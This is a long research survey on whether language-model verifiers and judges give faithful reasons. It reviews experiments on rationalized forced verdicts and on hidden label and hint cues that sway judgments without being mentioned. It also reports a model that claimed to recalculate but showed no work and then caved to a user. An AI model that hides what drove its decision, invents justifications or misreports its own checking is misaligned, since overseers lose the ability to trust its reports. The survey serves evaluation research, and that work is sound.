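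The tests come from research on question answering. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted cues that pointed to particular answers and found that models rarely mentioned the cues, even when the cues changed their answers. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the written reasoning to see whether the answer changed. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave hints to models trained to reason at length and reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 39% of the time.

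### Editing the notes behind a decision

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested twelve models on tasks where written notes fully determine the decision. In one task, a model marks six to eight items about a student's chemistry answer true or false, then adds up their weights to get a grade. A step verifier that turns step labels into a verdict on the whole solution works similarly. The researchers flipped some of the model's marks and asked it for the grade again.

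The averages below come from the published results for the twelve models.

| Task | Decision follows from the model's own notes | Decision follows from the edited notes |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 58% |
| Checking claims | 70% | 55% |
| Checking statements against tables | 29% | 48% |
| Predicting a program's output | 46% | 30% |

Somov and colleagues emphasise a larger drop, of about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the tasks. They get it by comparing the first column with the share of cases in which the decision followed from the notes both before and after the edit. That share can be lower even if the model follows its notes equally often before and after the edits. In chemistry grading, the largest Qwen3 model followed its notes in 83% of cases before the edits and 83% after, but did so both times in only 70%.

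The program task gives more convincing evidence of failure. The same model's predictions matched its own trace 74% of the time but the edited trace only 17% of the time. The model could probably work out the output directly from the short program, so it had little need for the trace. A step verifier could likewise rely little on its critique when a step is easy and more when the step is hard.

The inconsistency largely disappeared when the models passed their notes to a tool that calculated the decision. A program can likewise derive the verdict on a solution from its step labels, but that doesn't make each label follow from its critique.

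### Forcing a wrong verdict

Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. A researcher can therefore fix the verdict and let the model write a justification around it. Devasier (2026) did this with LLaDA-8B in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, giving the model 500 real-world claims with evidence for each and room for a justification of about 48 tokens.

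With the wrong verdict in place, the justifications divided as follows:

- 44% contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer.
- 37% reached the wrong verdict through faulty logic.
- 13% invented facts that weren't in the evidence.
- 6% failed in some other way.

One claim was that the US Senate had confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The evidence confirmed the appointment but gave no date. The model justified the verdict "false" with an invented date, September 26. For another claim, Jammu and Kashmir had never been on a United Nations agenda, according to the evidence, but the model interpreted this as meaning that the UN had removed it. A second language model sorted the justifications into categories that Devasier had drawn up after reading about 50 of them, so the percentages are approximate.

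More than half the time, then, a forced verdict produced a rationalization. In most other cases it produced an inconsistent critique.

These justifications also affected the verdicts. Devasier kept them, masked words such as "true" and "false", and had the model choose the verdict again. The model was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when given justifications written by people. A bad justification can therefore lead the model that wrote it to a wrong verdict, even if the model wrote it to fit a verdict.

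LLaDA normally fixed its verdict within the first few filling steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. Delaying the verdict until 90% of the justification was filled in lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 71.9%. This result may not carry over to mathematics, where intermediate steps are often needed to reach a verdict. Step verifiers also mostly write from left to right, though a researcher can force a verdict on them by placing the label before the critique.

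### Labels that should make no difference

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between pairs of answers or stories and briefly give a reason. They added labels about who had written each text, or when. On 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times when it was labelled as new and the second as old, and 42 times when the labels were swapped. Gemini chose the first answer 58 times and 42 times, respectively. On the stories, swapping the date labels changed GPT-4o's choices by 16 points and Gemini's by only 4.

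The reasons cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a label. The required format also put the choice before the reason, so the written reason can't have produced the choice.

A larger experiment followed in May 2026. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, built a set of 1,000 summaries and used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges. In most of their tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The researchers kept the texts fixed and varied the labels:

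- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: summary 1 is labelled as the work of a language model and summary 2 as the work of an older extraction program. (With paraphrased pairs, the second label is actually false.)
- Flip: the two labels are swapped.
- Placebo: the summaries carry official-looking badges that say nothing about quality.
- Reveal-After: the judge decides with swapped labels, then sees the Truth labels and decides again.

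The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred summary 1 when asked directly for a verdict.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

To measure movement in verdicts, Tapwal and colleagues compare each condition with Blind and calculate what share of the movement went towards the summary with the favoured label:

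$$\text{LAO} = \frac{\text{shift to favoured}}{\text{shift to favoured} + \text{shift to other} + \text{shift to ties}}$$

Only increases count. Under Truth, Gemma's preference for summary 1 rose from 54% to 100%, so the shift is 0.46 and LAO is 1. Because LAO is a ratio, it can also be high when the preference barely changes. With a different judging method, Qwen2.5-7B had an LAO of 0.77 with a shift of 0.01.

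Under Flip, LAO is zero for all five judges, but the counts suggest that this does not reflect resistance to misleading labels. A judge that favoured the "language model" label should have switched to summary 2 when the labels were swapped, but all five still preferred summary 1, three of them exactly as often as before. The labels clearly changed the verdicts, but the judges don't seem to have followed the labels' meaning.

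The Reveal-After results are also ambiguous. The judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after seeing the second set of labels. Mistral changed 76% even though it had chosen summary 1 every time under both Truth and Flip, so it may have been reacting to the correction itself.

### Did the explanations follow the labels?

Tapwal and colleagues also compared explanations in cases where the verdict stayed the same. They turned each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how far it had moved:

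$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(\text{explanation with labels},\ \text{explanation without})}{2}$$

A value of 0 means the vectors point the same way, 0.5 means they are unrelated, and 1 means they are opposite. The reported averages of 0.75 to 0.81 would make two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries nearly opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe. The published figures may instead be the share of explanations that change by more than a set amount, a measure the researchers also define.

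A second measure is the share of explanations that are closer to a description of the favoured label than to one of the other label. This share was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama and at most 0.10 for the rest, so most explanations were closer to the description of the other label. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that labels change verdicts than that explanations adapt to them.

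Padding one summary with redundant text had smaller effects. It moved 4% to 11% of direct verdicts towards the padded summary, and 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that matched the padding. A confident tone had similar effects on the verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues ran each test once and reported no confidence intervals.

### Writing the evidence before the score

The same researchers tested two remedies. The first had judges consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. Without labels, these judges called 71% to 84% of pairs ties. With the Truth labels, ties fell to between 8% and 22%, and the judges preferred summary 1 in 66% to 92% of all pairs. Padding changed 9% to 14% of their verdicts, more than when they judged directly. The criteria may have given them more ways to justify a preference.

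The second remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, has three stages:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, and gives no verdict.
2. The notes are then fixed, and the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 using only those notes.
3. The scores determine the verdict, and the justification has to refer to the notes.

Judges using this method rated 82% to 94% of pairs as ties in each of the Blind, Truth, Flip and Placebo conditions. They changed only 5% to 22% of verdicts in Reveal-After, and padding changed at most 2%.

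"Tie" is usually the right answer for near-identical summaries, and a judge that answered "tie" to everything would look almost perfectly resistant to labels. The method needs a test on pairs that differ in quality, where a useful judge has to detect the difference without being influenced by the label. The judge also has the labels in its input while it writes its notes. Fixing the notes stops it from rewriting them to suit a score, but the labels can still bias what it first writes.

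A step verifier could use the same order, quoting the step and recalculating it before giving a label. Software could then check the quotation and the calculation.

### Is an unmentioned cue proof of unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out a hint may only make an explanation incomplete. They gave models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as an answer attributed to a Stanford professor. In their main tests, when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning left it out at least 80% of the time, similar to earlier findings.

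They then sampled the reasoning repeatedly. The chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the professor hint was close to 90% for one small model and below 50% for two others. For hints hidden in metadata or formatting, extra samples hardly raised that chance for these models. Some omissions therefore look like the result of brevity, but others persist across repeated samples.

Their strongest argument concerns cause. Let x be the question, $x_h$ the question with a hint, c the ordinary reasoning and $c_h$ the reasoning written after seeing the hint but without mentioning it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are

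$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)]$$

The indirect effect is measured by removing the hint from the question but keeping the reasoning it led to. With the professor hint, this effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models, which means the reasoning had helped to change the answer.

A critique can contribute to a verdict and still leave out what prompted the objection. Suppose the verifier is given a note saying that a professor found a mistake in step 2. The verifier invents a mistake there, and the invented mistake leads it to reject the step. The critique isn't wholly unfaithful, because it contributed to the verdict, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the note had prompted the objection.

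This defence is weaker for GPT-4o and Gemini in *The Silent Judge* because both models gave their choices before writing any reasons. Their reasons were brief, though, so they may have omitted the label because they were incomplete.

Results also differ depending on how a study decides whether a text "mentions" a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three detectors to the same 10,276 responses from twelve models. A hint had changed the answer in every response. The table gives the percentage of responses each detector counted as faithful.

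| Responses | Keyword patterns | Patterns plus three model judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |
| Hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree | 96.8 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| From DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| From Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |

The patterns match any mention of the hint, while Sonnet judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer. Switching from the second detector to Sonnet moved Qwen3.5-27B from first place to seventh. The 39% reported earlier for DeepSeek-R1 also came from different prompts and a different model version, so it can't be compared directly with any of these figures. Researchers who test verifiers should publish both the change in verdicts, which can be measured without a detector, and their rule for counting mentions.

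### Deciding before the reasons are complete

A verifier's probability for its final label is little evidence of when the verdict became fixed. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) explains that once a judge has generated an argument for a verdict, the verdict word only copies the argument's conclusion. Researchers therefore have to look earlier in the text or inside the model.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked Qwen3-4B simple questions, such as whether four numbers had an even sum, and required a five-line reply with the verdict last. At each token they calculated

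$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

where each probability is for giving that verdict next. They counted the model as committed once one answer had at least 88% of the combined probability and kept its lead. On average this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, including in some cases where the verdict was wrong. The researchers don't claim that this makes the reasoning unfaithful. The model may already have written out the sum, in which case an early preference is just what honest reasoning would produce.

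How much a model relies on its written reasoning seems to depend on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B by reading their internal activity and by making them answer before they finished reasoning. On easier questions that mainly required recall, the final answer was detectable long before the written reasoning revealed it. On difficult science questions, the models showed more signs of genuine reasoning. Stopping early saved up to 80% of tokens on the easier questions and 30% on the difficult ones, with similar accuracy. A step verifier's critique might likewise have little effect on its verdicts about easy steps but be necessary for judging hard ones.

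Some of a model's answers can be detected before it does any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers altered the internal activity associated with such an answer and got the model to change it. In the reasoning that followed, the model sometimes invented facts to support the new answer and sometimes gave reasons that didn't lead to it.

Studies of judges provide related evidence. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) uses activity before the verdict to predict whether four judges would reverse their choice if the two answers were swapped, though prediction alone doesn't establish cause. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports changing verdicts by editing activity in 41 judges. The edits first worked at a median of 58% of the way through a model's layers, the successive stages that process each token. This indicates where in the layers the decision is made, but not whether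 it is made before or after a critique is written.

### Steering a step verifier

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* reports the clearest intervention on mathematics step verifiers. The researchers noticed that when Qwen3-8B missed an error, its critique often repeated the faulty calculation, and they suspected that the model's verdict on a step was already partly determined before it began its paragraph on that step.

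To test this, they collected flawed solutions for which the verifier sometimes found the error and sometimes approved everything. They recorded its internal activity at the paragraph break just before it discussed the faulty step, and calculated

$$d_{\text{strict}} = \bar{h}_{\text{found}} - \bar{h}_{\text{missed}}$$

where each $\bar{h}$ is the average activity in those cases. They then added a multiple of this difference at every paragraph break while the verifier checked new solutions. A second vector, made from correct solutions, pushed it towards leniency.

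At the most effective settings, the strict vector led the verifier to approve a third fewer flawed solutions, and the lenient vector cut false alarms by 56.5%. These figures are for the best of several layers and strengths on one set of problems, so they may overstate the typical effect.

The critiques changed along with the verdicts. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The verifier approved this step without steering, but with strict steering it calculated the correct result, x + 59, and rejected the step.

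This shows that activity before a paragraph can influence both the reasons and the verdict. It doesn't show that the verdict was already fixed and the reasons had no effect on it. Steering might have made the verifier recalculate, which might then have led to the rejection. But more careful checking can't fully explain the effect, because applying strict steering everywhere also made the verifier reject many more correct solutions.

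The verifier's internal activity also contained some information about a solution's correctness before it wrote anything. The researchers trained a small classifier to read this information and choose between strict and lenient steering. On Hard2Verify, the full method raised the share of first errors located by FARE-20B, a verifier trained for this task, from 28.5% to 37.3%. The share of correct solutions it accepted rose from 76.2% to 81.0%, which is only about two more solutions. The verifier apparently had not used all of this information in its ordinary critiques.

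### A test for step verifiers

No one seems to have published truncation, forced-verdict or cue tests on mathematics step verifiers. Claims that these verifiers' critiques are rationalizations therefore rest mainly on the steering experiment and on studies of judges that evaluate summaries, factual claims and pairs of answers.

The missing tests would be fairly simple to run on benchmarks with human step labels. A researcher could stop each critique at 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and ask the verifier for a label each time. If the labels on difficult steps were already settled and accurate at 0%, the critiques would contribute little to the verdicts, but if accuracy rose as the critique grew, they would be helping. The researcher could then force the labels "correct" and "incorrect" in turn to see how readily the verifier produces a justification for each, and use the human labels to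 identify which justifications were false.

A further test would build on the earlier example of a verifier that blames a sign error but really reacts to the negative fraction. The researcher could give it four solutions:

| | Ends in a whole number | Ends in a negative fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Sign handled correctly | 5(x − 2) = 2x + 8, x = 6 | 5(x − 2) = 2x − 12, x = −2/3 |
| Sign error | 5(x − 2) = 2x + 16, x = 2 | 5(x − 2) = 2x + 8, x = −2/3 |

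A verifier that checks the sign should reject both solutions in the bottom row, while one that is biased against negative fractions should reject both in the right-hand column. The two verifiers could write the same true critique of the bottom-right solution, but they would disagree about the top-right and bottom-left ones. Comparing verdicts across hundreds of such sets, with the same wording throughout, would show how much each feature affected the verdicts, whether or not the critiques mentioned it.

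## What measurements of long verification chains show about overthinking, looping and changing verdicts

A verifier built on a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, can write thousands of tokens before it gives a verdict. The verifier can use the extra text to redo a calculation and catch an error, but it can also abandon a correct judgment, repeat itself or run out of tokens. Measurements seem to conflict on whether longer reasoning helps or hurts more often. In one set of tests the longest critiques were mostly failures, while in another all three verifiers did better when they reasoned for longer.

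### Verdicts that never arrive

Khalifa and colleagues gave four reasoning models 2,000 solutions from the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. They asked for a critique of each step, then a boxed "yes" or "no" for the whole solution. Many outputs contained no readable verdict. Some models solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, then answered in the wrong format. Others ran out of tokens while still checking, or kept repeating themselves.

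The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 example critiques. The table gives the percentage of outputs without a readable verdict. DeepSeek trained the small R1-Qwen models on reasoning generated by its larger R1 model.

| Model | OlympiadBench, before | OlympiadBench, after | Omni-MATH, before | Omni-MATH, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 51.4 | 1.4 | 55.1 | 2.4 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 18.2 | 1.1 | 20.9 | 1.4 |
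| R1-Qwen-14B | 13.3 | 2.3 | 18.6 | 2.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 7.9 | 15.1 | 10.9 | 7.9 |

QwQ is the exception. Its average rose slightly, from 9.4% to 11.5%, because the increase on OlympiadBench outweighed the drop on Omni-MATH. Elsewhere, the same work gives QwQ's starting figure on Omni-MATH as 3.2%, which would mean an increase on both benchmarks. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the rise to their fine-tuning method, which trains only a small set of added weights, but the same method worked well on their 14B model.

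QwQ's F1 score on OlympiadBench still rose from 51 to 73 with training, even as more of its outputs became unreadable, so the training must have done more than fix the format. (Random guessing scores 39 on this measure, which is not the balanced F1 used elsewhere.) Asking QwQ to name the first wrong step before answering yes or no also raised its F1 on OlympiadBench, to 65.4, but increased the share of unreadable verdicts to 18.3%. Choosing the prompt with the fewest unreadable verdicts would therefore have meant choosing one with a lower F1.

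### Why failures pile up near 8,000 tokens

Before fine-tuning, R1-Qwen-14B's accurate critiques were mostly under 3,000 tokens long. Its inaccurate ones varied more in length, with a sharp spike between 7,000 and 8,000 tokens. Khalifa and colleagues limited their fine-tuned verifiers to 8,192 tokens, and the original model probably had the same limit. A critique that hits the limit before giving a verdict counts as inaccurate, however good its reasoning. The spike therefore mostly reflects unfinished critiques and is little evidence of whether long reasoning leads to wrong conclusions. Some of these critiques might have reached the right verdict with a higher limit.

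A critique can get stuck in a loop. In one example, QwQ was checking a solution that evaluated (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at three points. According to QwQ's summary, the solution claimed that x = −2 makes the denominator zero. The denominator is −4, so the error was easy to catch. QwQ instead generated the objection that the problem gave the function as "numerator over denominator", and repeated it over and over.

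R1-Qwen-14B got stuck in a more interesting way. It was checking a solution for the value of

$$x = 1 + \cfrac{1}{1 + \cfrac{2}{1 + \cfrac{1}{1 + \cdots}}}$$

The model found a real algebra mistake in step 6 and concluded that the solution was flawed from there on. It then checked the value numerically and got about 2.414, which is the value of the first denominator. Its own algebra had correctly given √2, or about 1.414. The model went back and forth between the two numbers and never settled on either. The mistake in step 6 was already enough to reject the solution, and the extra check led the model away from a correct verdict.

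A verifier can also raise doubts about a solution and still approve it. In a third example, R1-Qwen-14B called a geometry solution's symmetry argument "hand-wavy" and questioned whether the angles had to be 45 degrees. It then guessed that the answer was correct anyway and wrongly said "yes", with "some reservations".

### Training on short critiques with correct labels

To make the training examples, Khalifa and colleagues took solutions that people had already labelled step by step and had QwQ write four critiques of each. They kept a critique only if it had a readable label for every step, all its labels matched the human ones, and it was no longer than 4,096 tokens. They also deleted anything QwQ wrote after its last label. The 1,000 examples averaged 1,037 tokens. After training on them, the 14B model mostly wrote between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens.

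The filter selected for format, accuracy and length together, so the results don't show how much the length limit contributed. The researchers did test the label check, training one verifier on 65,000 critiques that matched every human label and another on 128,000 critiques in which only the last label had to agree with whether the final answer was right. The first verifier was clearly better. Neither filter examined the reasons given for the labels, so a critique with correct labels and an invented explanation could pass both.

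A later comparison raises doubts about how much fine-tuning improved the 14B model's ability to find errors. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) scored critics on locating the first error in ProcessBench solutions. The fine-tuned 14B verifier scored 63.3, while R1-Qwen-14B without that training scored 68.8. In this test, a second model read each critique and extracted the step number, so a badly formatted verdict could still count. Much of the improvement that Khalifa and colleagues measured may therefore have come from finishing critiques and following the format. This explanation remains uncertain because the two tests used different prompts and asked for different verdicts.

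### When one "incorrect" leads to another

Khalifa and colleagues also noticed that once their verifier had labelled a step incorrect, it became more likely to label later steps incorrect. They call this step label interference and give no figures for it. Some of this may be legitimate, since some labelling rules count a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake. The interference is a fault when the earlier step was actually correct, or when the later step doesn't depend on it.

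Suppose a verifier checks correct ten-step solutions and has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each step until its first false alarm, then a 50% chance for every later step. It rejects 18% of the solutions, the same share as if the chance had stayed at 2%, because one flag is enough to reject a solution. But the share of correct steps it flags rises from 2% to about 6%. If we assumed independent false alarms at that 6% rate, we would wrongly predict that it rejects almost half of the solutions.

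On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 rejected far fewer correct solutions than its false alarms on individual steps would suggest. Interference could be one reason, though nobody appears to have tested for it. One test would be to force the label on one step to "correct" and then to "incorrect", and compare the labels that follow.

### More effort or more votes

OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-5 models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Pandit and colleagues compared these settings for labelling every step in Hard2Verify. The table shows balanced F1 scores. GPT-5's low-effort score is calculated from the reported relative gain of 12.3%.

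| Verifier | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.5 | 74.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5 | about 76 | 85.8 |

Pandit and colleagues then tried to match the high-effort score of gpt-oss-20B by combining short checks. They collected 32 low-effort outputs for each solution, drew groups of 4 to 16 at random, and took the majority label for each step. The score hardly changed. They suggest that checking is a sequential task, so spending more time on each step helps more than combining several quick judgments.

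A simpler explanation is that most checks miss the error, so the majority vote misses it too, as happens with repeated reviews of whole solutions. If gpt-oss-20B at low reasoning effort accepted at least 90% of correct steps, its balanced F1 of 59.7 means it caught only 43% to 45% of wrong ones.

Sampling several critiques worked better in other tests. Khalifa and colleagues found that, for the same number of tokens, averaging the scores of independent critiques did about as well as having the verifier recheck a single critique, and sometimes slightly better. In Tang and colleagues' *RefCritic* experiments, sampling up to 64 critiques improved judgments of solutions to AIME 2025 problems by about 4%, with a smaller gain on OlympiadBench. These tests scored whole solutions, where a verifier has several chances to detect an error. Averaging also gives some weight to a minority of critiques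 that object, which a majority vote on each step would discard.

### Do the results conflict?

The results are mostly compatible, because critiques vary in length for different reasons. In the tests of untrained verifiers, the model controlled the length of its critiques. Hard solutions tend to produce both longer critiques and more mistakes, so length and error would be correlated even if the extra checking helped.

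*ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a similar problem with a small model that checks factual claims against documents. The model was most accurate when its explanations were of medium length. It tended to accept claims too readily when its explanations were short and to reject them too readily when they were very long. The paper warns that length is not the cause, since longer explanations went with harder claims. Difficulty may not be the only hidden factor. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that length often reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data.

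*Know When to Stop* (2026) compares solvers' reasoning of similar length and finds more recalculation and self-contradiction in the reasoning that ended in wrong answers. This doesn't prove that recalculation caused the errors, because a model may recalculate more when it is already failing.

The effort settings give better evidence because Pandit and colleagues ran each verifier on the same solutions at every setting, which rules out difficulty as an explanation for the gains. But developers train these models to use the settings, so the results don't show what happens when someone makes a model continue after it would have stopped.

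Khalifa and colleagues tested that on 200 Omni-MATH solutions. Each time the verifier finished, they added a phrase such as "Let me double check" or "Did I miss something?" and let it continue, for up to four rounds in all. They changed the phrase each round because repeating one made the verifier repeat its previous check. The untrained judge's score fell after about 16,000 tokens, but the fine-tuned verifier held up better. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a similar decline in models solving problems. When researchers replaced the end of the reasoning with "Wait", accuracy rose at first, then fell as the output became repetitive.

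Reinforcement learning can make critiques both longer and more accurate. When Tang and colleagues used it to train R1-Qwen-14B as a critic, the model's average critique grew from 3,000 to 8,000 tokens and its ProcessBench score rose from 68.8 to 77.1. The untrained model had often failed at around 8,000 tokens, the trained model's average length. Training changed more than the length, so the extra tokens may not explain the higher score.

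### Helpful and harmful reversals

A reversal is helpful if it turns a wrong verdict into a right one, and harmful if it does the opposite. Suppose a share a of a verifier's verdicts is right. If further checking corrects a wrong verdict with probability h and spoils a right one with probability b, the new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1 - b) + (1 - a)h$$

Rechecking improves accuracy only if h/b is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy of the first verdict, h is the probability of correcting a wrong verdict, and b is the probability of reversing a right one. A verifier that is right 60% of the time gains if it is more than 1.5 times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to reverse a right one. At 90% accuracy, it has to be more than nine times as likely, so rechecking is riskier when the first verdict is more reliable.

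Results from models solving problems are consistent with this. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), helpful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones when the model had few tokens to use, but beyond 7,000 tokens the harmful ones were more common. This shift came at 2,000 tokens on the easiest problems and 8,000 on the hardest. In 54 of the 80 harmful changes the researchers read, the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected a correct answer, and in 10 the text had degraded.

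Estimates of how often models lose a correct answer depend heavily on the definition. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) follows models after the first point at which they would have answered correctly, and finds that the chance of still being correct fell to about 20% after roughly 100 more steps. That figure probably overstates the harm, because reasoning that continues for another 100 steps tends to concern hard problems, and the first correct answer may have been a lucky guess. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) looks for cases where a model had the right answer within its first 2,048 tokens but ended with a wrong one, and finds only two in its evaluation set for each of the two model sizes tested.

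The direction of a reversal also matters for a step verifier. If rechecking only changes verdicts from "correct" to "incorrect", it works like rejecting a step after any objection, so the verifier catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

Nobody seems to have published counts of helpful and harmful reversals within step verifiers' own critiques. Khalifa and colleagues provide only individual examples. In the continued fraction example, the verifier found a real error and then got lost in its reasoning. In another, their fine-tuned verifier checked the claim that cutting a small cube from the corner of a block leaves its surface area unchanged. It rechecked the claim by counting the faces that disappeared and the new ones that replaced them, and correctly kept its label.

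### How often a recheck changes anything

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to classify reasoning models' rechecks of earlier results as they solved competition mathematics problems. About 85–95% of these rechecks only confirmed the result. *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also used a model for labelling. It found that a 32-billion-parameter model repeatedly verified correct information in about 60% of its solutions to MATH-500 problems, but in only 6% of its solutions to grade-school problems.

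Useful rechecks are rare, but they still matter for accuracy. Whenever a model began a recheck, Long and colleagues inserted a sentence telling it to move on. This shortened the reasoning by 11–13% but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

They did better with a more selective program, which looked up the 30 most similar rechecks from earlier problems and stopped the new one only if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary. This made reasoning 8–9% shorter. Compared with no intervention, two models were about half a point more accurate and the third was about 0.9 points less accurate. The wording of the interruption also mattered, because a weak one such as "No need to check" could make the model start the same check again and again.

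These figures don't show how often a recheck replaced a correct result with a wrong one, because GPT-5 sorted rechecks only into those that corrected an error and those that confirmed a result. The share of useful rechecks also varied with the source, and was about 30% in the collection that the program searched, at least twice the share in the main analysis. A verifier reading someone else's flawed solution may find errors more often than a solver rechecking its own work.

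### Doubt compared with a neutral second request

A phrase like "Did I miss something?" hints that the answer is wrong. If a verifier then changes its verdict, the cause could be the rechecking or the hint. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated these causes for ordinary questions. They replayed a conversation in which a model had already answered, added one line from the user, and asked for the answer again. In the control, they left out only the user's line.

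On moral questions, asking "Are you sure?" had little more effect than the neutral request, with an average difference across models of no more than about 3 percentage points. Telling the model its answer was wrong had a larger effect, about 8 points. Models differed widely, and GPT-6 Astra changed its first answer only twice in 24,000 replays.

Moral questions have no agreed answer, so a reversal can't be scored as right or wrong. Huang and Zhang therefore also asked six models to follow a repetitive calculation and say whether the result was above or below a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation when challenged, showing new work in 70–91% of its replies to four of the six polite lines, compared with 15% of its replies to the neutral request. When it recalculated, its final answer was correct 85–94% of the time.

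Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in when a user said they were fairly confident of the opposite answer, and it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. In one case the true result was 87 and the threshold was 93.5. Haiku had correctly answered "smaller", although it had miscalculated the result as 93. After the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate carefully, but it showed no calculation, gave the result as 94 and switched to "larger". It also changed its answer after a neutral request on up to 26% of the longest calculations. Without the neutral request as a comparison, those changes would also have looked like responses to the user's disagreement.

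Counting reversals alone would make the two models look alike, even though one was correcting itself and the other was giving in. The same could happen with step verifiers, so a test of rechecking needs human step labels as well as a neutral control.

Huang and Zhang also tested whether written reasoning makes an answer harder to change. They replaced Sonnet's earlier answer with a wrong one, either alone or with a full calculation containing one planted mistake. Including the calculation made two of the challenges less effective, by 29 and 41 percentage points, though Sonnet still corrected the answer in 57% and 38% of those cases. The calculation did not have this effect under every kind of challenge or in both models they tested. If step verifiers react as Sonnet did, a detailed critique based on an invented error could make a false alarm harder to reverse than a bare "incorrect" would.

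## What proof-grading studies show about leniency toward fluent solutions

Incorrect proofs written by models rarely include an admission that the model couldn't solve the problem. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,700 incorrect proofs and found such an admission in only 114, all but five of them written by OpenAI's o3. Tone is therefore a poor guide to correctness, and comparing model graders with mathematicians on whole proofs shows how well the graders judge correctness without relying on it. Most of these graders are general models prompted as judges, not trained step verifiers.

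### Agreement with mathematicians

Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 people with olympiad experience label 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 70.6% and GPT-4.1 61.4%. Since 64% of these proofs were flawed, marking every proof incorrect would have matched the human labels more often than GPT-4.1 did.

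Two people who graded the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. If each errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which gives p ≈ 5%. GPT-5 agreed with human grades 89.3% of the time, so its error rate q satisfies 0.893 = 0.95(1 − q) + 0.05q, which gives q ≈ 6%, close to the human rate. But most disagreements between the human judges arose because one had overlooked an error. If people and models tend to overlook the same errors, both rates are higher than these estimates.

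Those accuracies don't show whether the graders were too lenient or too harsh, but *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of error. Five models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems, and 48 experts with doctoral-level training scored them from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.9 counts as a pass, and the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows three of the seven model judges, in percent. The two approximate figures were calculated from the others.

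| Judge | All proofs passed | Passed, of those the experts failed | Failed, of those the experts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2 | 74.8 | about 2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1 | 38.0 | about 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2 | 39.6 | 12.3 |

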